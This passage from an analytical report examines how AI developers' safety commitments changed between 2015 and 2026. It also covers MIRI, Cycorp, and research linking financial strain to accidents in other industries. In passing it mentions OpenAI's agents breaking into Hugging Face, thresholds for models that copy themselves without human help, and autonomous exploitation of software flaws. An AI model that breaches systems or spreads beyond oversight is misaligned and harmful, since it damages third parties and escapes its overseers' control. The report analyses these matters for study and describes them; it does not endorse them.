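One staff member disagreed, and MIRI included the objection in a footnote to the announcement. The dissenter accepted a short push on policy but thought that research was MIRI's advantage over the longer term, and that scientific advisers and decision-makers at the laboratories would respond better to technical evidence than to philosophical argument. In comments on Malo Bourgon's post, one supporter wondered whether people hired for technical skill could do political work, and a critic predicted that MIRI would gain little influence and discourage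 others from doing the research.

A plateau would weaken both of MIRI's reasons for turning from research to campaigning. Technical research would have more time, and the public alarm that followed GPT-4 would probably fade. If MIRI means what it wrote, it should move back towards research. Outsiders might see that as inconsistent, although it would follow from the same purpose. Continuing to campaign only because it had hired campaigners would be better evidence that MIRI had drifted from that purpose.

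Nobody yet knows whether MIRI would keep its purpose without the people who set it. Yudkowsky has been there since 2000, and he and Soares, now its president, published a book in 2025 arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. MIRI is therefore an example of a founder's constancy more than an institution's. Some former staff have pursued the same purpose elsewhere, including Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher in 2020 who is now at Anthropic. A lack of money may test MIRI's commitment sooner than a change of leadership. MIRI ended 2024 with several new teams, and according to an automatic summary of its update (MIRI, 2024), it had reserves for about two years' spending, with later funding uncertain.

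### Cyc and the plan to write down common sense

Doug Lenat, who started Cyc, had made his name with programs that discovered mathematical ideas and then ran out of interesting things to find. He concluded that the programs knew too little about the world. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what they lacked: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Hardly anyone writes such things down, because every reader knows them.

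Lenat planned for his staff to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, in a logical language, until Cyc knew enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest for itself. He liked to compare entering knowledge by hand to priming a pump. Once Cyc could learn from text, it would also run its own experiments.

Cyc was too expensive for a professor to fund. In Computer History Museum's *AI* (2020), the transcript of a reunion of expert-system pioneers, Lenat recalled that the project needed a couple of thousand person-years, or four to five centuries at the pace of his Stanford group. Hindsight may have inflated that figure, since his first published plan, from 1985, allowed about 150 person-years for entering the encyclopedia articles he had in mind. In 1984 he moved to MCC, a new research consortium in Austin, Texas. About 20 American companies, frightened by Japan's national computing project,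 had each agreed to pay it $2 million to $3 million a year for ten years, and Congress had changed the law so that they could do research together without antitrust suits.

By the mid-1990s the Japanese project was failing, and Lenat told the Computer History Museum that the companies backing MCC were more afraid of mutual fund managers than of Japan. MCC began taking government contracts to keep operating. At the end of 1994 Lenat left with the Cyc project and turned it into a private company, Cycorp.

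### How Cycorp paid for its goal

Cycorp took on no debt and its employees owned all the stock, so nobody outside the company could replace Lenat the way investors had replaced the managers of the expert-system firm Inference. He was still chief executive in 2018 and defended his approach until he died in 2023.

The company supported itself through contracts instead. By 2005 about half its revenue came from American government agencies and the rest from companies. One Pentagon surveillance programme paid it $9.8 million in 2003. The company also spent several years building a database of terrorists and their attacks, and it turned doctors' questions about heart patients into database searches for the Cleveland Clinic. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for banks that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. The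 system inferred from an old organisation chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and it contained a rule that people who sit next to each other are acquainted.

Customers who hired Cycorp to make their databases work had no reason to care whether Cyc would one day teach itself. This protected the goal of a self-teaching Cyc, since no customer could cancel it, but the work for customers also took up much of the staff's time. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the money Cycorp earned pushed it in the direction it needed to go.

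Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the writer Yuxi Liu's totals of roughly 30 million statements, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The early costs are less certain, because Cycorp claims that Cyc cost $100 million in its first decade, while an older figure for the whole cost up to 2002 is $60 million. Lenat regularly expected the breakthrough within a few years.

| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
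|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The pump would be primed by 1995 | In 1995 he expected Cyc to start learning by itself within ten years |
| 2001 | 100 million statements by 2007, about as much as a typical person knows | About 15 million by 2015 |
| 2016 | Cyc was essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge | In 2023 staff still checked each new statement by hand |

If the pump metaphor were right, and each piece of knowledge made the next one easier to learn, the cost of adding a statement should have collapsed. By one reconstruction, it fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. A sevenfold drop over such a long time could come from ordinary practice, or from business rules being easier to enter than common sense, since clients have usually written them down already.

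### Isolation and slow correction

Academic researchers might have pressed this point in the 1990s if they could have examined the system. Cycorp published little after it left MCC and kept the full program private. It released a small free version in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. Marcus, an admirer, calls this secrecy the biggest problem with Cyc from an academic point of view in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* (2023). He and Lenat spent Lenat's last year writing down what the project had taught them, including why it failed when it did, but never finished the manuscript, which had reached nearly 40,000 words.

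Anonymous former employees have described a similar problem inside the company. They say that programmers with a deadline often wrote special-purpose code to get an answer, and that Lenat believed Cyc had derived the answer from general principles. Nobody has verified these stories. If they are true, the goal lasted partly because Lenat didn't hear how little the daily work had to do with it. He had started Cyc because he thought expert systems would fail, but he told the pioneers' reunion that Cycorp was "effectively" an expert-systems company, the last large one left.

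Cyc's worst obstacle was that it could not reliably translate ordinary English into its own logical language, so it could not learn from books. Neural networks, which Lenat had dismissed for decades as shallow pattern-matching, turned out to be much better at language. In his last paper, Lenat accepted that chatbots often understood English better than Cyc did and proposed combining the two. ABBYY, a software company, spent more than $80 million on a comparable attempt to translate through a hand-built language of meanings. It changed course by the early 2010s, when it saw that it could not compete with Google's translations. Anyone could compare ABBYY's results with those of a rival doing the same job, but Cycorp never exposed Cyc to such a comparison.

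Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later worked at Google, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives. A field benefits when a few people pursue unfashionable ideas, as the neural-network researchers of the 1980s showed. But those researchers published, so others could build on their work when computers became fast enough.

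### Why one project changed its methods and the other did not

MIRI, with about 20 researchers, and Cycorp, with between 50 and 200 employees, were both small. Both kept their most important work private and had a founder who stayed for decades. They had different funders and defined themselves differently. MIRI's donors paid for an outcome and left the method to its leaders, and Bourgon writes that if an old MIRI belief proves wrong, "we should just ditch" it. Cycorp's product was its method, so the company would have had nothing to sell if Lenat had given up on hand-written logic.

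A safety organisation that wanted Cycorp's kind of independence would also need something to sell, perhaps audits or monitoring tools. Its customers would then be the companies it was supposed to restrain. Cycorp didn't have this conflict because its customers had no reason to oppose its goal of giving computers common sense.

Patient funding alone was not enough to sustain these projects. Carnegie Group, another of the expert-system firms, raised money from companies that wanted to use its technology, much as MCC did. Mark Fox, one of its founders, told the Computer History Museum that it had grown to 300 people and more than $30 million in revenue by 1997, when the founders lost confidence in the managers. Fox had moved to Toronto and none of the other founders volunteered to return and run the company, so they sold it, although it was profitable. Symantec, which began with a $25,000 science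 grant and a plan to let people query a database in plain English, found that computer security paid better.

All of these stories come from people who were still around to tell them. Lenat joked at the reunion about staying in business "when none of you have". Another guest, Denny Brown, mentioned Coherent Thought, a firm he had joined in 1987. It was trying to raise more money in 1990 when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and its investors closed it. Coherent Thought was not on the organisers' list of companies to ask about.

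## Safety commitments at AI companies during rapid progress, 2015 to 2026

Unlike MIRI and Cycorp, the leading AI companies have had better systems, more staff and more money nearly every year since 2015. A forecast about how companies will treat safety commitments during a plateau has to start from how these companies have treated them while capability was rising. Google, which owns DeepMind, and Meta were already large businesses when they made their AI safety promises, so they offer a rough comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were founded with safety as a goal.

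### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any careful and well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept this promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contained a promise that was easier to check. OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, gave itself four years to solve the problem, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that period.

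*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI allotted the team far less in its quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published research, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

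The promise was also vague. One source said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it dissolved the team of about 25 people after ten months. The announcement also said other teams would contribute, so OpenAI could have counted their computing power toward the promised amount.

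Because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had "to date," it became a smaller share of the total every year. If OpenAI's total computing power had tripled annually, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been less than 1% of the total by mid-2026. If the company had stopped buying chips during a plateau, the share would have remained a fifth. Such a promise is easiest to keep when computing power is growing quickly, but Kahn's sources say that OpenAI still did not keep it.

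Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and stopped working at OpenAI after Altman returned. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure computing power for it. Five of them said the shortage worsened after the dispute, while another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team lost influence before its shortage worsened, while the published wording stayed the same.

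After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. That change of method might be reasonable, but it does not explain why managers had earlier refused the chips.

### Dissolved and reorganised teams

*Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team later in 2024. Its Mission Alignment team, created that September, lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". In dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the team a support unit that explained the company's purpose. Despite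 its name, the team did not study how to align AI systems.

Closing the team therefore removed no safety test. The closure may have mattered more for teaching OpenAI's many new employees the company's purpose, though seven people could not have done much of that at a company its size.

The third case is disputed. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects such as biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. OpenAI then denied disbanding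 the team and said that strong research leaders in each subject all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

In both accounts, different people lead the work on different dangers. The accounts differ on whether these people still belong to a team, which matters if a model combines moderate risks in several areas and somebody has to judge the overall risk. Even a united team could not have blocked a release, because under OpenAI's rules an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

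In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had made a similar change, splitting up its Responsible AI team and moving most of the staff to its generative AI product group. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI. Safety staff who work beside product engineers can catch problems early, but they may answer to managers who need the product to ship.

### Promises that depend on rivals

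OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It originally allowed the company to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its risk scale with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also introduced a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

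*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the update. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, said that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs its decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models adapted by further training), though he was glad to see an update at all. Other specialists praised the clearer risk categories. The condition about overall danger should rule out most uses of the competitor clause, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition, and would do so when it wanted to release something.

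In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because the measures would protect society only if everyone took them.

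Anthropic made the largest change to its safety commitments. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

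The policy gives a collective-action problem as the main reason. If careful developers paused while careless ones continued, they would leave the careless ones to set the pace and lose their own ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it finished. Anthropic also cited a political climate opposed to regulation, and a level of security against theft that the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible".

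Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise had never been unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second widened this to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Until 2026, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

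Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept, and they note that the burdensome consequences of reaching a threshold gave the company a reason to deny having reached one. Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and promised new public reports on risk. But Williams and Freund also think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse.

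Anthropic's reasons partly justify the revision. The ambiguity of the tests was new evidence about what works. But Anthropic had already provided for a version of the collective-action problem in 2023, and it concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". To the extent that it relied on this problem, the company weakened its commitment because of a forecast about its rivals, although nobody had found the danger to be smaller.

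### Pledges about weapons and surveillance

In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". It included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Human Rights Watch replied that the reversal showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law.

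Other companies had also loosened their restrictions. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Meta opened its Llama models to American national-security agencies, which its terms had excluded. Like Google, Meta presented this as a way to help the United States compete.

Anthropic had also moved towards military work, but it set two limits. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that in early 2026 the company refused to allow the use of its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics said its agreement allowed broad military use. The refusal also brought Anthropic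 some commercial benefit, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

Anthropic's limits on military use of its model Claude were narrow. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Claude's possible role, he said he did not know how the military had used it, but that such a use would not cross the company's limits because a human made the final decision.

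Anthropic refused the Pentagon around the time it dropped its implied promise to pause, so neither episode alone is a fair summary of the company. Refusing a particular use meant losing one customer, and the company could do it alone, whereas a pause would have put the whole business at risk for an unknown period.

### Commitments that companies kept

Anthropic's policy led it to add safeguards before they were proven necessary. In May 2025 the company activated stricter protections for its most capable models, including programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It did this as a precaution, without being certain that the models had passed the threshold, and says the cost was reasonable. In April 2026 it also released Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, only to selected organisations.

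OpenAI's framework faced its hardest case so far in August 2026, soon after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking, and that new safeguards were guiding the pace of development. On September 1, the company's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive it.

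OpenAI applied the rating even though it had begun rewriting its framework during this assessment and could have used the rewrite to avoid the rating. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology had warned Goldman and Kahn in 2025 about companies that play down a risk just as their systems approach it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

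In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on future systems and, by Kahn's account, did not deliver. But three years later it accepted using a similar percentage, though probably of a different total, to monitor the systems it already had. OpenAI may have found an incident that everyone had seen more persuasive than a danger that was still hypothetical.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and lost ground to competitors as a result. If so, OpenAI accepted alone the kind of disadvantage that Anthropic had said it could not commit to in advance. The two positions are compatible, because a company can choose to pause after an incident without having promised to.

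### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its summer 2026 grades, it gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
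|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause alone if their models approached danger limits. Meta had made its pledge only in February 2025, when its first framework said it would stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". They also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had recently endorsed slowing or pausing AI development, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under rules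 everyone could verify.

The grades are a poor measure of whether companies have weakened their safety commitments. Anthropic kept its C+ after dropping its implied promise to pause, and Meta's grade rose although the reviewers said it had weakened its own promise. An overall grade also reflects many other changes, and the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use in this edition.

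Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members of the panel are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies, all with low grades, did not answer the institute's survey. One of the four, Mistral, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. These criticisms affect the grades more than the finding about pauses. Anyone can check that finding for Anthropic and Google DeepMind by comparing old and new versions of their policies.

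The two companies founded with a focus on safety have the highest overall grades, but both are also on the list of companies that weakened their pledges, along with Google DeepMind and Meta. Being founded for safety seems to go with better safety practice in general, but it did not stop either company from weakening its most demanding pledge.

### Compliance with the 2023 White House commitments

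*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether 16 companies kept promises they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

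Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained AI system. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe, and some signatories hardly develop models. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct.

OpenAI earned its top score on evidence up to the end of the year in which it dissolved the Superalignment team. The two are consistent because a company needs only enough public evidence of such work to meet an indicator like "Advance AI safety research", and a team that received a tenth of its promised computing power could still publish papers. The study also measured compliance only once, so it can't show whether compliance was rising or falling.

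### Which causes the companies named

| Date | Company | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved the Superalignment team | More emphasis on testing current models |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Turned a danger threshold into a prompt for further tests | The abilities were less dangerous than it had thought |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge on weapons | Global competition |
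| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped testing for persuasion before release | The risk did not fit its criteria |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards | Rivals might release without comparable ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its implied promise to pause | Rivals, unclear tests and the political climate |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Divided preparedness work by subject (details disputed) | Streamlining before a stock-market listing |

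Companies cite competition as the reason for their largest retreats from safety commitments. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from case studies of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It uses public documents to compare how much authority each company's ethics staff had, whether they could escalate concerns, and how much pressure there was to release products. All four companies had visible ethics structures, but Frimpong found that these were mostly advisory and lost influence as competition increased. His examples include Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

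The study can't establish that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that were under strong competitive pressure and already had public controversies, so he had no calmer company for comparison. He coded the documents alone, used only public sources and interviewed nobody. His evidence on Microsoft is thin, as he partly concedes, because little conflict there has become public.

Companies changed some commitments after their beliefs changed. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that models with an early level of ability to operate and copy themselves without human help did not require the safeguards it had planned. Reaching that level would instead prompt more testing. It is less clear whether OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in 2025 also followed a change in beliefs. The company had decided to track only risks that met several criteria, including being measurable,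 severe and new. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release. But a risk that is hard to measure may still be large, and OpenAI moved its handling of persuasion to its usage rules and to monitoring after release.

OpenAI later returned to that topic in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation. The company published the framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, so the law may preserve a topic that a company has dropped from its voluntary rules.

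The US government has pushed for both looser and tighter limits on AI. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for a restriction, while the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of the company's Fable 5 model in June 2026 on national security grounds. Anthropic cited a lack of government action as one reason for the February rewrite. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created this problem themselves by stalling regulation for years.

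None of these companies said it had weakened a safety rule to earn more money, although the reported listing comes close. Outsiders did suggest this motive. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues" when it dropped persuasion. Companies have an obvious reason to blame their rivals instead, and the desire to make money is often hard to separate from the desire to keep up, since a company that falls behind also loses customers.

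### What the record implies for a plateau

All these changes came while capability was rising fast, so commitments can erode without a plateau. Money was plentiful, and the growing danger should have strengthened the case for keeping commitments. A plateau could strengthen or further weaken them, depending on why the companies changed course. If the cause was competition, a plateau that eased the race would remove that pressure, but if the cause was a desire for revenue, a plateau that reduced sales would make things worse. The record doesn't show which was the cause, because competition, spending and capability all grew together.

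Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because rivals would overtake it. A period of slow progress across the industry would test that reason, since the company should then be able to keep such a promise without being overtaken. However, its policy does not require it to restore the promise. OpenAI's clause likewise specifies when the company may relax its safeguards, but not when it must tighten them again.

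Many current rules would also apply less often in a plateau, even if no one changed them. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that phrase excludes every new model once the frontier stops moving, although it could also mean the frontier of 2023. OpenAI promises to publish its safety findings with each frontier release, so it would publish them less often if it released fewer frontier models.

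One of Anthropic's main promises about competitors would also be unreliable during a long plateau. The company promises to delay a highly capable model until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If it reached that level of capability shortly before progress stopped, its rivals would have years to catch up, and the promise would lapse when they did, even if Anthropic had not solved the safety problem. Another clause would then require Anthropic to match its competitors' safeguards, but only if it had strong evidence that all of them had good ones.

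Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is the rule most likely to keep working, because the deadline depends on the calendar. Even in the fourth year of a plateau, a report on old models would require somebody to examine how people were using them and whether the safeguards worked. The company can change this rule too. It took 13 months to first revise the policy, but after the February 2026 rewrite it issued four more versions by July 8, according to the changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

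### The perceived slowdown of August 2025

For a few months in 2025, many people believed that AI progress was stalling. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and it disappointed users who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Commentators asked whether the technology had reached its limits. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the "doomer" story of rapid takeoff had been wrong.

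AI capabilities kept improving with GPT-5. METR estimated its time horizon at a little over two hours, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's previous best model, from that spring. But the belief that progress had plateaued makes the episode a small test of whether urgency about safety fades. The belief had an immediate effect in politics, which fits Leicht's prediction that safety advocates would lose credibility if AI seemed to slow down.

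The companies' rules changed less. OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biological risk to GPT-5's reasoning model as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In September, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation. New models from Google and Anthropic had largely ended the gloom by late November. Anthropic's rewrite came three months later, with the company citing rapid progress.

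Four months of doubt is a weak test of safety commitments, because companies set their budgets a year ahead and investment in AI kept growing. No company published the share of staff or computing power it gave to safety in those months, so a small cut would have gone unnoticed. The episode suggests that published rules survive a few months of bad press, but it offers little evidence about what happens after years of it.

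### OpenAI's flat revenue in autumn 2026

The second partial test is still under way. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and its third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion was almost three times that of a year before. But its adjusted operating loss that quarter was larger than its revenue, at $10.9 billion. Its models kept improving throughout, so this is at most a commercial stall without a capability plateau.

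Such a stall isolates one pressure that a plateau might bring, a shortage of money. If that pressure erodes commitments, cuts to safety work should follow at OpenAI, but it is too early to tell. The dispute about the preparedness team and the rewriting of the framework both began before the reported stall, so flat revenue can't have caused them. In late November, with revenue flat, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would bind OpenAI as well as its competitors. They did not specify the threshold for the first check or how a company would pass it, so the proposal has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up.

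The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August will be more informative, because reducing a 20% computing overhead would save money immediately and customers would probably see no difference. OpenAI could show whether it has reduced the overhead by publishing the figure every quarter, alongside its revenue.

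## Financial pressure and safety spending in other industries

OpenAI's revenue has been flat for too short a time to show how a shortage of money affects safety work. Airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants have much longer records, which economists have used to study how accident rates change with a company's finances. Several studies found that accidents or injuries rise by roughly 5% to 12% when money is tight or managers are straining to meet a profit target. The main exceptions are nuclear plants that moved into competitive markets and mines during price booms, and they help explain when financial pressure harms safety.

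### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She tested whether an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) predicted its number of accidents the following year, controlling for the number of flights, their average length, the airline's experience and where it flew. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, which at the accident rates of the early 1980s is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

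To test whether good management explained the link between airlines' profits and safety, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link became stronger, so permanent differences between managers can't explain it, although a change of managers could still have improved both at once.

The main weakness is that accidents are rare. The average airline in the sample had 1.3 a year, and a fatal one about every six years, so the estimate is imprecise and only borderline significant. The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines and absent at the largest, but there were too few accidents to establish the difference. Rose found a clearer difference in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable.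 These figures are harder to interpret because safety-conscious airlines may report more of their incidents. One of Rose's explanations for the difference between small and large airlines is that federal inspectors watched the largest more closely, which left them less room to cut back on safety.

Rose's main method also removes the effects of anything that hit all airlines in the same year. That is sensible for studying airlines, but a plateau might leave every AI company short of money at once, and her comparison can't show what would happen then.

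A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Every 10% of distance from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The two studies seem to disagree about airlines in trouble, but Rose measured the level of profit and the later study measured distance from a goal. An airline with thin margins every year can be close to its own goal, while an airline having a disastrous year can't reach its goal even by skimping on maintenance.

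### Profit targets, debt and workplace injuries

Something similar happens in factories and shops. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at American workplaces with how well the parent firm had done against stock analysts' profit forecasts. Managers have good reason to fear missing a forecast. eBay's share price once fell 22% after the company missed by a penny per share.

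A study of workplace injuries and earnings pressure used 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' own summary, reports an injury rate about 12% higher at firms that met or just beat the earnings forecast than at other firms. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports this as about one worker in 24 injured at those firms, compared with one in 27 at the others.

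Injuries were higher where these firms had raised output per worker or cut discretionary spending, a broad category that includes training and oversight. Caskey and Ozel inferred that the firms were spending less on safety, but they did not observe safety budgets or managers' motives. The relationship was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which firms can lose over a poor safety record.

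Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms with more analyst coverage, especially where unions or internal controls are weak. A publicly traded AI company might therefore face pressure to cut safety work just before its quarterly results, but also more questions from outsiders about that work.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examines shortage of money more directly, using government injury data from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6% higher the next year. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that they had caused the borrowing. The effect is larger than earlier estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine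 reduces injuries.

Firms choose how much to borrow, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress temporarily cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad from 35% to 5.25%. Injuries fell at firms that had such profits.
- Credit dried up in 2007 and 2008. Injuries rose at firms that had a lot of debt falling due.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. Injuries fell at workplaces that did not produce oil but belonged to oil producers.

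In estimates based on these events, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Each comparison has flaws. The firms with debt falling due in the crisis already differed from the others beforehand, and the oil comparison includes only 19 oil-producing firms. But the three events affected mostly different firms, so a single hidden cause is less likely to explain all three results.

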